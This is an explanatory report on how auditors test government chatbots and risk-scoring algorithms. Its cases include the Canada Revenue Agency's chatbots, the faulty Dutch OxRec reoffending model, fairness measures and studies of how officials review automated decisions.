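Canada's national auditors tested both a chatbot and the staff who answer the same sorts of questions by phone. Between February and May 2025 they made 167 calls to the tax agency's contact centres and asked general questions about tax and benefits. They also checked a sample of 153 recorded calls from real taxpayers. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025) gives the share of accurate answers from human agents:

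| Subject | Auditors' own calls | General questions in recorded calls | Questions about the caller's own account in recorded calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual taxes | 17% | 50% | 93% |
| Benefits | 56% | 89% | 98% |
| Business taxes | 54% | 80% | 71% |

The figures differ so much because the auditors and real callers asked different questions. The auditors asked only about tax matters, while real callers with general questions might just want a phone number for another office. Only about 20% of answered calls are general. Someone with a general question about income tax therefore has reason to worry about the 17%, but it doesn't mean that agents get 83% of their work wrong. The recorded figures for general questions have a different weakness, since they probably come from about ten calls on each subject.

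The auditors tested the chatbot, Charlie, with far fewer questions. They asked it six, two on each subject, and it answered two correctly. Publicly available AI chatbots answered five of the six correctly. Charlie was a rule-based system, according to CFJC Today's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* (2025), so it worked quite differently from the language models it was compared with.

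Unpublished's *The CRA spent $18M on 'Charlie,' a new tax information chatbot* (2025) reported that Charlie was wrong 66% of the time, but the auditors asked it only six questions. Even if they had picked those questions at random, two correct answers would be consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from about 4% to 78%. The results also don't show that Charlie, at 33% accuracy, did better than the human agents, at 17%, because the agents' figure is for individual taxes and Charlie answered only two questions on that subject.

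Some of the questions were also outside Charlie's scope. Auditor General Karen Hogan told MPs that the agency had loaded it only with general information on personal income tax, so it struggled with business questions (*Evidence of meeting #10 for Public Accounts in the 45th Parliament*, openparliament.ca). A test should still include such questions, because a shopkeeper who opens the chatbot doesn't know what it covers. The reference answer should say that the chatbot can't help and give a link or phone number for somewhere that can. Marking these questions separately would show whether Charlie's wrong answers were on subjects it was meant to cover or on questions it should have declined.

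The auditors found that the agency rated its own calls too generously. In a sample of business tax calls, the agency's quality evaluators rated every call accurate and complete. The auditors agreed that 90% were accurate but found only 50% complete. One evaluator passed a call after assessing a single answer, although the agent's other answers were wrong. The agency had increased its reviews from almost 20,000 calls a year to more than 132,000, but more reviews help little if reviewers overlook incomplete answers. Accuracy and completeness counted for only 9% of an agent's performance score, while keeping to schedule and handling calls quickly counted for 45%. Ontario's competition had a similar problem.

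The agency has since introduced a chatbot that uses a language model. According to a press article in the AI Incident Database, the agency said in late 2025 that the new chatbot was about 90% accurate, compared with a 70% "accuracy threshold" for Charlie. It also acknowledged that it couldn't say precisely how many questions the new chatbot had answered correctly. Counting them exactly would require marking every answer, but marking a random sample of 300 would give an estimate within about three and a half percentage points.

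Even small changes in accuracy matter at this scale. The new chatbot handled more than 657,000 questions between 23 February and 30 April 2026, according to the Canada Revenue Agency's *Canadians experience improved service delivery and responsiveness from the CRA* (2026). If it was right 90% of the time, it gave about 66,000 wrong answers.

Another Canadian team, the Canada.ca Experience Office (2025), has published more of its test results. It built AI Answers, a chatbot that covers the whole federal government, and tested it three times with real visitors.

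| | June–July 2025 | October–November 2025 | December 2025–January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions asked | 1,763 | 2,866 | 3,222 |
| Answers evaluated | 800 or about 230 | 994 | 1,155 |
| Accuracy | 94% | 95% | 96.7% |
| Positive user feedback | 88% | 77% | 65% |

This design is good because the questions came from the public, people who know the services marked the answers, and the samples were large enough to measure common errors. The office also compared accuracy in English and French and found it similar. Follow-up questions were slightly more likely than first questions to get a wrong answer, which a test of only single questions would have missed.

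The results still need careful reading, because the office that built the chatbot also ran the trials. It gives two sizes for the first sample, 800 questions in one place and 13% of the total in another. Its statement that experts evaluated 30% of all questions fits the smaller figure. The office also counted answers that were less than ideal as "accurate". In the second trial, 95% of answers were accurate, but only 80.5% were fully correct and useful. In the third sample, software marked 174 of the answers because they resembled earlier ones.

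The improvement from 95% to 96.7% is about as large as chance alone could plausibly produce, and the third trial used different web pages. Users' opinions worsened. The office attributes this decline to more complex topics, which may be right, but the decline also suggests that users want something the accuracy score doesn't measure. Markers often complained that links led to a general topic page instead of the page the person needed.

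The markers also found mistakes in the departments' own web pages. Staff at the employment department discovered that their website had outdated instructions for submitting forms, and other departments found gaps in their pages. The staff knew how their services really worked, so they could check the website as well as the chatbot.

### Testing while a system is in use

A test result goes out of date when the system changes, whether through a supplier's update or a change to the material it draws on. AI Answers looks up government web pages when someone asks a question, so an edit to a page can change an answer even if nobody touches the chatbot. The Canada Revenue Agency planned to expand its new chatbot's source material from 6,000 web pages to more than 18,000 in November 2025, according to its *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)* (2025). Results from before that expansion wouldn't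 show how well the chatbot handled the new pages, or whether adding them made it worse at questions it used to answer correctly.

A department can rerun its fixed set of cases after every known change and also mark a random sample of real outputs each month to catch new kinds of question and unannounced changes. Marking an AI scribe's notes requires keeping some recordings, with patients' consent. Under Ontario's guidelines, doctors should review each note, but the products didn't require them to confirm that they had, so a lack of complaints from doctors would be weak evidence that the notes were right.

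Neither check covers tools that the department doesn't know its staff are using. Between April and August 2025, 12,000 Ontario government staff visited about 400 AI websites, according to the Auditor General of Ontario. Microsoft's security software gave 244 of the sites a score of five or less out of ten, which the auditors treated as unsafe or unsecured. Microsoft Copilot Chat, the one AI chatbot the government had approved for general use by staff, accounted for only 6% of their use of such tools.

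The scores measure how well a website protects data, so they don't show whether its answers were right. The ministry could see which sites staff visited but not whether they uploaded someone's health card or licence. It has blocked high-risk sites since the audit and says Copilot Chat now has about 23,000 users a month.

Training might have steered more staff towards the approved tool. The government's course covered false information, bias and privacy, and the auditors thought it was comprehensive. But it was voluntary, and by August 2025 only 1,800 of the 55,000 staff had completed it.

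## Audits with access to the model and its records

Checking a system's outputs shows how often it is wrong but rarely why. An auditor who can also read the code and the case records can trace an error to its cause, find out when it began and look for the people affected. In the Netherlands, inspectors with this access discovered that probation staff had used an incorrectly programmed formula since 2018, although the correct one was publicly available in a scientific journal.

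### What each kind of access adds

Auditors may get anything from a few printed results to a full copy of the system.

| What the auditor has | What it makes possible | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs from ordinary use | Marking them against reference answers | How the system handles cases that haven't come up |
| Permission to submit invented cases | Changing one detail at a time | Why the output changed |
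| Documents and the published formula | Working out what the output should be | Whether the software follows the documents |
| Code and parameters | Finding the faulty line, dating it, and running millions of cases | Whether the design was any good to begin with |
| Training data | Seeing whom the model learned from, and looking for wrong labels | How well it works on people today |
| Decision records and later outcomes | Counting errors among real people and comparing groups | Errors in cases that nobody checked |

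Access to the code is especially useful for finding rare faults. Suppose a benefits program miscalculates claims that start on 29 February. A tester who submits 300 claims with random start dates will probably include none with that date. An auditor who reads the code can see that the program treats 29 February separately, and then test that date.

A dispute in Poland shows how little outsiders can settle from a system's outputs alone. Polish prisons have been introducing a tool called PSORR, whose forecast of reoffending affects whether a prisoner gets early release. According to Rzeczpospolita's *Najniższe ryzyko recydywy to 20 proc. Tak działa algorytm oceniający więźniów*, the lowest risk PSORR can assign is 20%. A defence lawyer objects that some of her clients are certain not to reoffend, and an academic replies that no prisoner's risk is ever zero. Neither argument establishes whether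 20% is too high or too low. To find out, someone would have to count how many of the prisoners with the lowest scores committed another crime.

In December 2025 the Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights asked the Polish justice ministry for the tool's source code, factor weights and error rates. It received none and complained to a court in July. The foundation could use the weights to see where the 20% comes from, but it would need the error rates to judge whether the tool works.

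### The faults in OxRec

Dutch probation officers advise prosecutors, courts and prisons on people suspected or convicted of crimes. From 2018 they had to use OxRec, a predictive model from the University of Oxford that estimates how likely someone is to reoffend within one or two years. They used it more than 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024, weighing its score alongside their own judgement. The Dutch Justice and Security Inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid) examined OxRec in 2025, in its first investigation of algorithms, and describes the work in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*. The inspectors read the code, the design documents and the version history, which records every change to the code.

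An officer enters 13 characteristics of the person being assessed, such as age, sex, work and drug use. Each answer has a parameter that adds to or subtracts from a score. For violent reoffending, being a woman subtracts 1.364 and misusing drugs adds 0.4117. A formula turns the total into a percentage, which the software labels low, medium or high. For reoffending of any kind, "medium" runs from 30% to 50%.

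The inspectors found three faults in the software:

- It used the prisoners' formula for people who were not in prison, and the other formula for prisoners. Prisoners' scores came out too low and other people's too high.
- It treated anyone who had spent less than six months in prison as a non-prisoner.
- Its parameter for drug problems, in the estimate of general reoffending, was 0.512. The published figure is 0.571.

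The first two faults happened to cancel out for short-term prisoners. The software counted them as non-prisoners and then, because of the swap, applied the prisoners' formula to them. Correcting only the swap would have made their scores wrong, which is a good reason to repeat every test after every repair.

The drug fault is small but can change someone's risk category. In a model of this type, a drug problem should multiply a person's rate of reoffending by e^0.571, or 1.77, but the software multiplied it by e^0.512, or 1.67. Ignoring an adjustment for Dutch conditions, someone whose risk should have been 51% would have received about 49%, and so been classed as medium risk instead of high.

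Other problems came from OxRec's design. The developers fitted it to data on 37,100 people who were in Swedish prisons between 2001 and 2009, but Dutch officers also used it on suspects who had not been convicted. Before the launch, the developers tested it on 15,401 Dutch people from 2011 and 2012 and found that it greatly overestimated their risk. They lowered everyone's estimate by the same factor, which corrected the average but kept the weights fitted to Swedish data. If unemployment matters less in the Netherlands than in Sweden, for example, scores would still be too high for unemployed people and too low for people with jobs.

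The test also measured how well OxRec ranks people. In randomly chosen pairs of one person who reoffended and one who didn't, OxRec gave the reoffender the higher score 75% of the time in Sweden and 68% of the time in the Netherlands. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Definitions differed for 11 of the 13 characteristics, which may explain part of the drop. In the Swedish data, having a job meant at least four hours' paid work a month, but Dutch officers also counted volunteering and looking after children.

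The Swedish model also used migration background and severe mental illness. The probation service left out the first because using it would be discriminatory, and the Dutch test data had no information on the second. Nobody refitted the model without them. Instead, the software gives everyone 30.75% of the parameter for a migration background, because 30.75% of the Swedish prisoners had one. An adjustment like this can be right on average for a large group but wrong for every person in it. The software also assumes that nobody has a severe mental illness, so a man with psychosis gets a lower score than the developers intended.

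### What the 21% refers to

Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid ran a simulation to measure the combined effect of the software faults and the missing characteristics. Its inspectors listed every possible combination of answers, more than 2.9 million. They calculated the risk for each combination twice, first as the developers intended, with the Dutch adjustment, and then as the probation service's software did.

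| | Any reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Category as intended | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Category too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Category too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| Percentage score too low | 75% | 58% |
| Average underestimate | 4.9 percentage points | 1 point |
| Average overestimate | 6.2 points | 0.8 points |
| Largest errors | More than 15 points | About 5 points |

The violence scores were less affected because the formulas for prisoners and non-prisoners are more alike.

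The category was therefore wrong for about 21% of combinations in the first column and 6% in the second. According to the report's Annex B, these are shares of possible profiles, not of the people whom officers assessed. A profile that no officer has ever entered counts as much as one that comes up every week. Half the profiles in such a list describe women, whatever the share of women among real offenders. The number of people who got the wrong category each year could therefore be higher or lower than 9,000, which is about 21% of 43,500.

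The swap raised the scores of people who were not in prison, so overestimates may also be more common in practice than in the simulation if these people make up much of the caseload.

The inspectorate's own summary uses the phrase 21% of "cases", which makes the misreading easy. DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026) went further and reported that the system "gets it wrong 20% of the time". That also confuses errors in applying the formula with errors in predicting reoffending. The simulation compared the software with the developers' formula, so it shows how often the two differed, but not how often either correctly predicted who would reoffend.

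The probation service could find out how many real people were affected if it has kept the answers that officers entered. It could run those answers through the corrected formula and count the people whose category changes. The count would still be incomplete, because the software never let officers record a severe mental illness.

### Why nobody noticed for seven years

An officer can't detect an underestimate of 4.9 points from one case. The inspectors give the example of someone who gets 34% when the right figure is 39%. Both figures are "medium", and either is consistent with the person reoffending or not. Among 100 such people, about 39 would reoffend instead of the predicted 34, but chance often shifts a count by that much. The officer would need to follow roughly 700 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and officers often don't hear whether the people they assessed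 reoffended.

The service as a whole assesses more than 700 people a week, so it could have compared scores with outcomes two years later. It would have needed to check prisoners and non-prisoners separately, because the errors for the two groups ran in opposite directions and partly cancelled out. In the simulation, the average score across all profiles was only about two points too low.

Figures for such a comparison exist. 1848.nl's *Tweejaarlijkse Recidivemonitor* (2026), a government letter, explains that a research institute measures reoffending every two years and reports separate figures for people leaving prison and people finishing a community sentence or supervision. EenVandaag's *Hoe werken tijdens celstraf ervoor zorgt dat gevangenen later minder snel opnieuw* (2026) reports that nearly half of former prisoners are in trouble with the law again within two years, compared with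 about 34% of people who finished a community sentence or supervision. If OxRec's average scores had shown a much smaller gap, or none, someone might have suspected a swap. The comparison would be rough, since the national figures may define reoffending differently and cover different people.

Publishing the formula didn't help because the fault was in the software, which few people outside the service could see. The developers' test with Dutch data couldn't have caught it either, because it came before the launch. In 2020 a law professor, Gijs van Dijck, publicly criticised OxRec, but his concern was that its neighbourhood score could lead to ethnic profiling. Officers saw the final percentage without the parameters behind it. With STATIC-99R, a tool used for male sex offenders, they could see the points for each answer, and the inspectors found no faults in how the service had programmed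 it.

Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid also found too few software tests, no regular checks of the predictions and no single person responsible for the algorithms. A basic implementation check would have been cheap:

1. Get the formula from its original source, along with a record of any deliberate changes.
2. Ask someone who hasn't seen the software to put the formula in a spreadsheet.
3. Invent people who between them cover every route through the calculation, such as a long-term prisoner, a short-term prisoner and someone who has never been in prison, each with and without a drug problem.
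4. Compare the percentages from the spreadsheet and the software, including the decimals.
5. Explain every difference, and repeat the check after each change to the software.

An official who is comfortable with spreadsheets could do most of this. The choice of test cases matters, because testing the profile of a short-term prisoner with no drug problem would have revealed none of the three software faults. Comparing percentages also matters, because a checker who tried ten random profiles and compared only the categories would have had a 9% chance of seeing no difference for general reoffending and a 55% chance for violence.

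### What the inspectors did not examine

The inspectors examined how the service used the algorithms, but not the algorithms' scientific quality. They also did not study how much OxRec's scores changed officers' advice, or how prosecutors and judges weighed that advice. Nobody therefore knows whether the faults caused anyone to spend longer in prison or leave too early. The probation service's director told Dutch television that she couldn't rule it out but thought it very unlikely, DutchNews.nl reports.

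Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026) argues that nobody can establish afterwards whether probation officers would have given different advice, because a human judgement cannot be reconstructed. That is true, but the probation service could still identify the people whose risk category was wrong and look at their files first. It could start with the 97 published court judgments in which the inspectors found references to OxRec.

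The inspectorate warned the service in July 2025. The service corrected the swap that autumn and stopped using OxRec on 12 February 2026, the day the government sent the report to parliament. Struijs, an MP, asked why nobody had stopped the algorithm sooner, and Van Bruggen, the state secretary, replied that many staff first needed new working arrangements (Struijs and Van Bruggen, 2026, *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris*). During the pause, officers rely on their structured professional judgement, with safeguards such as a check by a colleague. The service plans to verify all the software before it brings OxRec back, and Van Bruggen expected to report on progress in autumn 2026.

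### Finding the errors nobody looked for

To learn whether a model's predictions come true, auditors need to know what happened to the people it scored. Checking the software against its formula can't show this, and the records are usually incomplete. If officials investigate only the claims that a model flags, nobody learns how many of the other claims were wrong. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

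Suppose a department receives 10,000 claims and its model flags 1,000. Officials investigate them all and find that 200 are wrong. The department now knows that one flagged claim in five is wrong, but not what share of all wrong claims the model catches. To estimate this, it picks 500 of the 9,000 unflagged claims at random, investigates them just as carefully and finds that ten are wrong.

| | Claims | Checked | Found wrong | Estimated total wrong |
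|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 1,000 | 200 | 200 |
| Not flagged | 9,000 | 500 | 10 | 180 |
| All | 10,000 | 1,500 | 210 | 380 |

Ten out of 500 is 2%, and 2% of 9,000 is 180. Adding the 200 errors found through flags gives a total of about 380, so the model caught about 53% of the errors. If the department had divided the errors it found through flags by all the errors it found, it would have got 200 out of 210, or 95%.

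The estimate is rough because it depends on only ten errors. Allowing for chance, the detection rate could plausibly be from 38% to 70%. If the department checked 2,000 unflagged claims and found 40 errors, the range would narrow to 45% to 61%.

The random check also shows that officials would have found about 38 errors if they had picked 1,000 claims by chance, so the model finds about five times as many for the same work. But the model also sends 800 people with correct claims for investigation. The random check adds another 490 such people, so the department should make the check as quick as it can and keep paying people during it.

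Unless officials also check a random sample of claims, a model can keep missing the same errors however often it is retrained. Suppose it misses most errors in claims from self-employed people. Officials then rarely investigate those claims, so the next version learns from records that contain few of these errors and keeps missing them. A random sample gives it some examples to learn from.

Investigators need to search flagged and unflagged claims equally hard. Hiding the scores, as the Department for Work and Pensions does for advances, helps with this.

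A reoffending score can affect the outcome it predicts. A man with a high score may get strict supervision that keeps him from reoffending, and his score then looks too high. Courts can't release people at random to find out what they would otherwise have done. Auditors can compare similar people who received different sentences, but those people may differ in ways that weren't recorded. The police also find more crime where they patrol more, so a high reoffending rate in one neighbourhood may partly reflect the extra patrols.

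### Differences between groups

With decision records, auditors can measure how a system treats different groups instead of only checking its inputs. The service had removed migration background from OxRec but kept income and a neighbourhood score, both of which the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights classes as likely proxies for race or nationality. Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid concluded that using them was unlawful without further safeguards, such as evidence that they substantially improve the predictions. But it did not count how often people from different backgrounds received high scores, so the size of any difference is unknown.

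The service had defended the neighbourhood score by saying that it changes the result by only 0 to 2% on average. Such a small effect also makes it hard to argue that OxRec needs the score. Someone with the data and code could settle the question by refitting the model without the two characteristics and measuring how much worse the predictions become, but nobody had done so.

Auditors did make such a count in a Dutch student finance case. Between 2012 and 2023, the agency DUO used a risk score to choose which students to investigate for falsely claiming the higher grant for students who live away from their parents. The score depended on the type of course, the student's age and the distance to the parents' home. It did not include ethnicity, but a student from a migrant family might be more likely to attend a vocational college or live near relatives.

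DUO held no records of students' ethnic backgrounds, but the national statistics office did and could report totals for each group without revealing any student's background to DUO. The totals showed that students with a non-European migration background were more likely to receive high risk scores than students of Dutch origin. The government apologised for indirect discrimination in March 2024.

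In *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm Using an Unsupervised Bias Detection Tool*, Holstege and colleagues (2025) used data on more than 250,000 students to examine whether auditors could have found the pattern without data on ethnicity. The tool groups students with similar characteristics and looks for clusters with unusually high risk scores. It found differences that matched the known ones. However, simulations showed that it can also mislead, so the researchers recommend it as a starting point for people to investigate who is in a cluster, such as one made up of young vocational students who live near their parents.

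When a process has several stages, auditors should count how many people from each group pass each stage. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model gives a high score to 10% of one group and 5% of another, and that staff then visit 60% of the first group's high scorers and 40% of the second's. Overall, 6% of the first group and 2% of the second are visited. The model makes the first group twice as likely to be visited as the second, and the staff's choices multiply that gap by 1.5, so fixing the model alone would not remove it.

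Amsterdam tried to remove such differences before launching Smart Check, a model meant to flag welfare applications that needed investigation. According to MIT Technology Review's *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025), the model used 15 characteristics and left out nationality, gender and age. The city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. Tests showed that the first version wrongly flagged people with a migration background more often than others, so the developers gave some training cases more weight to correct this.

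The city then tried the model on real applications for three months in 2023. It flagged more people than caseworkers did and was no better at identifying those who warranted investigation. The bias had also changed direction, with Dutch nationals and women now wrongly flagged more often. The city dropped the project. Selective labels may partly explain these results, since caseworkers had chosen whom to investigate in the past. Differences between old and new applicants may also have contributed. The pilot is good evidence that a fairness correction made on old data may not last, and that a short trial can reveal this before a system is fully deployed.

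### When measures of fairness conflict

Auditors who agree on all the numbers can still disagree about whether a system is fair. In a hypothetical example, a model checks 1,000 claims from each of two groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims | 200 | 100 |
| Claims flagged | 200 | 100 |
| Flags that prove right | 100 (50%) | 50 (50%) |
| Share of wrong claims caught | 50% | 50% |
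| Correct claims flagged by mistake | 100 of 800 (12.5%) | 50 of 900 (5.6%) |

Flags are right equally often in both groups, and the model catches the same share of errors in each. Yet someone with a correct claim is more than twice as likely to be investigated in group A as in the other group. The department could flag fewer people in group A, but then it would catch a smaller share of that group's errors. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved in 2016 that no risk score can satisfy three common definitions of fairness at once unless the predicted outcome is equally common in both groups or the predictions are perfect.

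The latest published results for the Department for Work and Pensions' advances model show this conflict. The model's flags are equally reliable for foreign and UK nationals, but it refers foreign nationals more often. If it referred 10% of foreign nationals' requests and 5% of UK nationals', and officials rejected half of the referred requests in each group, then 5% of all foreign nationals' requests would be delayed despite being acceptable, compared with 2.5% for UK nationals.

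The result for age is easier to interpret, because claimants aged 35 and over faced both more referrals and less reliable ones.

Which measure should matter most depends on the harm a flag causes, and choosing one isn't a technical question. A department might put most weight on whether its flags are equally reliable if a flag only causes a day's delay, but if it sends an investigator to someone's home, the share of innocent people visited seems more important. Ministers or managers should choose the measure publicly before they see the results, or they will be tempted to pick the one that looks best.

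Auditors should also check that the groups really differ. Group A's recorded error rate could be higher only because officials investigated that group more often in the past. Checking a random sample from each group would show whether this is the case.

### What carries over to language models

The methods that use records carry over best to language models. If a department keeps full logs, random checks work as they do for claims. If staff correct 200 of the 1,000 AI-written summaries they question, an auditor still needs a random sample of the summaries that nobody questioned. She can compare groups in the same way, for example by checking whether summaries of interviews held through an interpreter leave out more than other summaries do.

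Implementation checks carry over to chatbots only in part. An auditor can read the ordinary code around the model to see which standing instructions the model receives, which web pages the software retrieves and whether it cuts off long documents. A chatbot that never receives the second half of a ten-page letter has a fault as definite as OxRec's swap, and auditors can find it the same way.

Unlike the drug parameter, a language model's billions of parameters have no correct values in any published source. An auditor can confirm that a file of parameters is identical to the one that testers approved, but she can't tell from reading the parameters how the model treats carers. If the department rents the model over the internet, it usually doesn't have the file, and the supplier may not disclose the training data.

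Auditors cannot try every input to a model that takes text, so they have to test a sample. OxRec had about 2.9 million possible combinations of inputs, which a computer can work through quickly. By contrast, a vocabulary of only 1,000 words gives 10 to the power of 300 possible sequences of 100 words. Most are nonsense, but there are far too many to test.

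## Review of individual cases by officials

Auditors and testers examine a system periodically. Between audits and tests, the usual safeguard is case review, in which an official checks a single output before or after it takes effect. European and Canadian rules require a person to oversee many important decisions, on the assumption that the person will notice when the system is wrong.

An official reviewing a case needs information that didn't come from the system. If she reads only an AI-written summary of an interview, she can judge whether it sounds right, but not whether it matches what was said. She also needs time to look at this information and the authority to disagree with the system, and disagreeing shouldn't be much more trouble than agreeing. She also needs a way to recognise errors. She can spot a wrong wage by comparing it with a payslip, but a risk score of 34% that should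 be 39% looks normal.

### How review can add errors

Even a well-equipped reviewer will sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one. Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs, of which 300 (3%) are wrong, and officials review them all. They correct 60% of the wrong outputs, or 180, which leaves 120. But they also reverse 5% of the 9,700 correct outputs, which creates 485 new errors and raises the total from 300 to 605.

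These officials overrode the system 665 times, and 73% of those overrides made things worse. A manager who saw only the number of overrides might conclude that the officials were reviewing cases conscientiously rather than approving whatever the system produced.

Different invented figures give different results:

| Outputs that are wrong | Wrong outputs that reviewers catch | Correct outputs that they reverse | Errors without review | Errors with review |
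|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 60% | 5% | 300 | 605 |
| 3% | 100% | 5% | 300 | 485 |
| 3% | 60% | 1% | 300 | 217 |
| 10% | 60% | 5% | 1,000 | 850 |
| 10% | 30% | 5% | 1,000 | 1,150 |
| 20% | 60% | 5% | 2,000 | 1,200 |

If 3% of outputs are wrong, there are about 32 correct outputs for every wrong one, so reviewers who reverse 5% of the correct outputs add more errors than they remove, even if they catch every wrong one. Reviewers who catch 60% of errors and reverse 5% of correct outputs reduce the total number of errors only if the system is wrong more than about 7.7% of the time. Improving a system can therefore make its review harmful. If a supplier cuts the error rate from 10% to 3% and the review doesn't change, these reviewers go from removing a net 150 errors per 10,000 cases to adding a net 305.

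But some errors do much more harm than others. If a miss leaves a claimant without money for a month and a wrong reversal delays a correct payment by a day, the review in the first row would be well worth having, even though it doubles the number of errors. The review breaks even when a miss does about 2.7 times as much harm as a wrong reversal (485 divided by 180).

Reviewing all 10,000 outputs would also take the officials 1,000 hours, at six minutes each. In the third row, they would remove 83 errors, or one for about every 12 hours of review. That may be worthwhile for decisions about children's safety but not for sorting emails.

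A department can't tell which row it is in from a log of overrides. Someone has to compare the reviewers' decisions with reference answers.

### Child-welfare workers who saw the wrong scores

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff on a child-welfare hotline decide which calls to send for investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a predictive model that scores most calls from 1 to 20. It uses county records on everyone involved to estimate how likely the children are to be removed from home or reported again. If the estimated risk of removal was high enough, the software labelled the investigation mandatory, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to close the case without investigating.

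It later emerged that database queries had wrongly returned zeros for some of the model's inputs, so workers had seen scores that ignored, for example, a family's earlier contact with child welfare. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used this fault to study how workers acted when shown a wrong score, which nobody could ethically set up as an experiment. They recalculated the scores and analysed 11,802 calls, leaving out those where the worker had no choice.

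The workers did take the model into account. They sent about 45% of calls for investigation both before and after its launch, but they chose different calls afterward. Among calls that the correct calculation would label mandatory, the share they sent rose from 58% to 71%.

The hotline staff didn't follow the displayed score blindly, and they apparently recognised real problems that were not reflected in it. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% of calls for investigation if the score had been miscalculated as too low, compared with around 30% of the other calls. Where the correct calculation would have made an investigation mandatory, they sent about the same share of calls whatever score they saw, even when the displayed risk of removal was more than 12 points too low. Among the families that social workers then visited after a displayed score of 11 to 15,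 the social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low and for 15% of the others.

Workers were less good at resisting scores that were too high. They sent 66% of all calls with the "mandatory" label for investigation, and 57% of the calls given that label by mistake. Some of the mislabelled families may have needed an investigation because of what the caller said. Below the highest scores, workers treated calls with inflated scores much like calls with correct ones.

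The study's recalculated score is only the estimate the model should have given, so a worker whose decision didn't match it wasn't necessarily wrong. The recalculation also used records that sometimes changed as a case developed, such as who the suspected abuser was, although the researchers thought this mattered less than the zeros. Social workers visited only families the hotline referred to them, so the results of the visits can't show how many children the hotline wrongly failed to refer.

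De-Arteaga and colleagues discussed the results with county staff and suggested why review had worked. The workers could hear the call and open the original records, which were correct even when the score was not. They had learned to make these decisions before the model existed. They also saw the score without an explanation, which may have encouraged them to read the records.

Workers saw only the score, which may have hidden the fault. If the screen had listed the inputs, a worker might have noticed a zero where she knew there were several earlier referrals. Workers corrected many of the resulting errors without identifying the cause. The researchers also asked whether staff who joined after the launch, and had never decided a case without a score, would do as well.

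### Experiments with wrong advice

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports three experiments in the Netherlands. In the first, 605 people received a prediction that conflicted with other evidence in the case. Those who believed it came from an algorithm were no more likely to follow it than those who believed it came from a human expert. The second experiment, with 904 people, and the third, with 1,345 civil servants, had the same result.

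The study reported no evidence of automation bias, but it only compared people's trust in a machine's advice with their trust in an expert's. People didn't trust the machine more than the expert. They could still have trusted both too much, which would be just as bad for a claimant with a wrong score.

The second experiment also tested for what the researchers call selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction that matched a stereotype about the person's ethnic group, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. A benefits official who did the same might accept a high fraud score for a claimant from an ethnic minority but look for reasons to doubt the same score for someone else. The review would then give the minority claimant less protection from a mistake, even though both files would show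 that an official had reviewed the case.

The civil servants in the third experiment did not show this pattern. Shortly before the experiment, a scandal had broken over the Dutch tax authorities' use of an algorithm that treated nationality as a sign of risk in childcare benefit claims. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the first two experiments used members of the public, so the difference could also come from the civil servants' work. If the scandal was responsible, officials may become less alert as they forget it.

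Greek teachers treated a machine differently from a colleague only when the grading was too strict. Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, describes an experiment by the economist Rigissa Megalokonomou and two colleagues with more than 1,300 teachers. Each teacher saw a piece of student work in their own subject, a checklist of what was right and wrong in it, and a score of five out of ten. The researchers told some teachers that the score came from an AI system and others that it came from a colleague. The score was always wrong, because the work deserved eight for some teachers and two for others.

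When the score was too harsh, teachers who believed it came from AI ended up 22% further from the correct grade than those who believed it came from a colleague. When the score was too generous, its supposed source made no difference.

The teachers had said they considered AI less fair and less competent than a colleague, and most didn't want to use it. A harsh score seems to have made them think it more competent, as if strictness were a sign of rigour. The effect was largest among younger, more educated and more technically confident teachers, so a department that picks its most computer-literate staff as reviewers may not be choosing the most careful ones.

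Marking with a checklist is easier than making most official decisions, and each teacher did it only once. Caseworkers may also behave differently from teachers. But if the result holds in a benefits office, the errors that reviewers are most likely to leave uncorrected are those against the claimant, such as an unjustified refusal.

### What Dutch probation staff heard about their own judgement

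Dutch probation officers used OxRec, the reoffending score with the swapped formulas, for more than seven years. In principle, the arrangement was sound. Their service told them that they could depart from the score and that it did not replace their judgement. They also had plenty of independent information from already asking about matters such as the person's work, housing and attitude.

In an internal training podcast, staff heard that their own judgement was as reliable as tossing a coin. The podcast also discussed what to do when OxRec rates someone's risk as low and the officer thinks it is medium. One speaker suggested checking whether the percentage was only a point or two short of medium and adjusting the professional judgement on that basis. On average, OxRec's underestimates were larger than a point or two.

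The software also made it easy for officers to agree with OxRec. It showed the OxRec result immediately before officers entered their own conclusion, and copied the result into the report automatically. An officer who disagreed had to give reasons. The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid saw a risk of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a figure one has just seen.

Inspectors interviewed five officers and heard that the score counted as much as an officer's own estimate, left officers with less to think through and justify, and sometimes settled doubtful cases. Some officers also said that they still had to explain their conclusions in full and could depart from the score. Five people can't represent a whole service, but their accounts fit the training material.

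The officers' conclusions matched OxRec in 78% of cases in 2023 and 2024. This doesn't show that they deferred to it, since an officer and a sound model should often agree, and nobody knows what the officers would have concluded without the score. Officers agreed with the sexual-offence tools, which had no software faults, in 82.1% of cases. The two rates cover different offenders, but a manager who looked only at them would have seen little sign that anything was wrong with OxRec.

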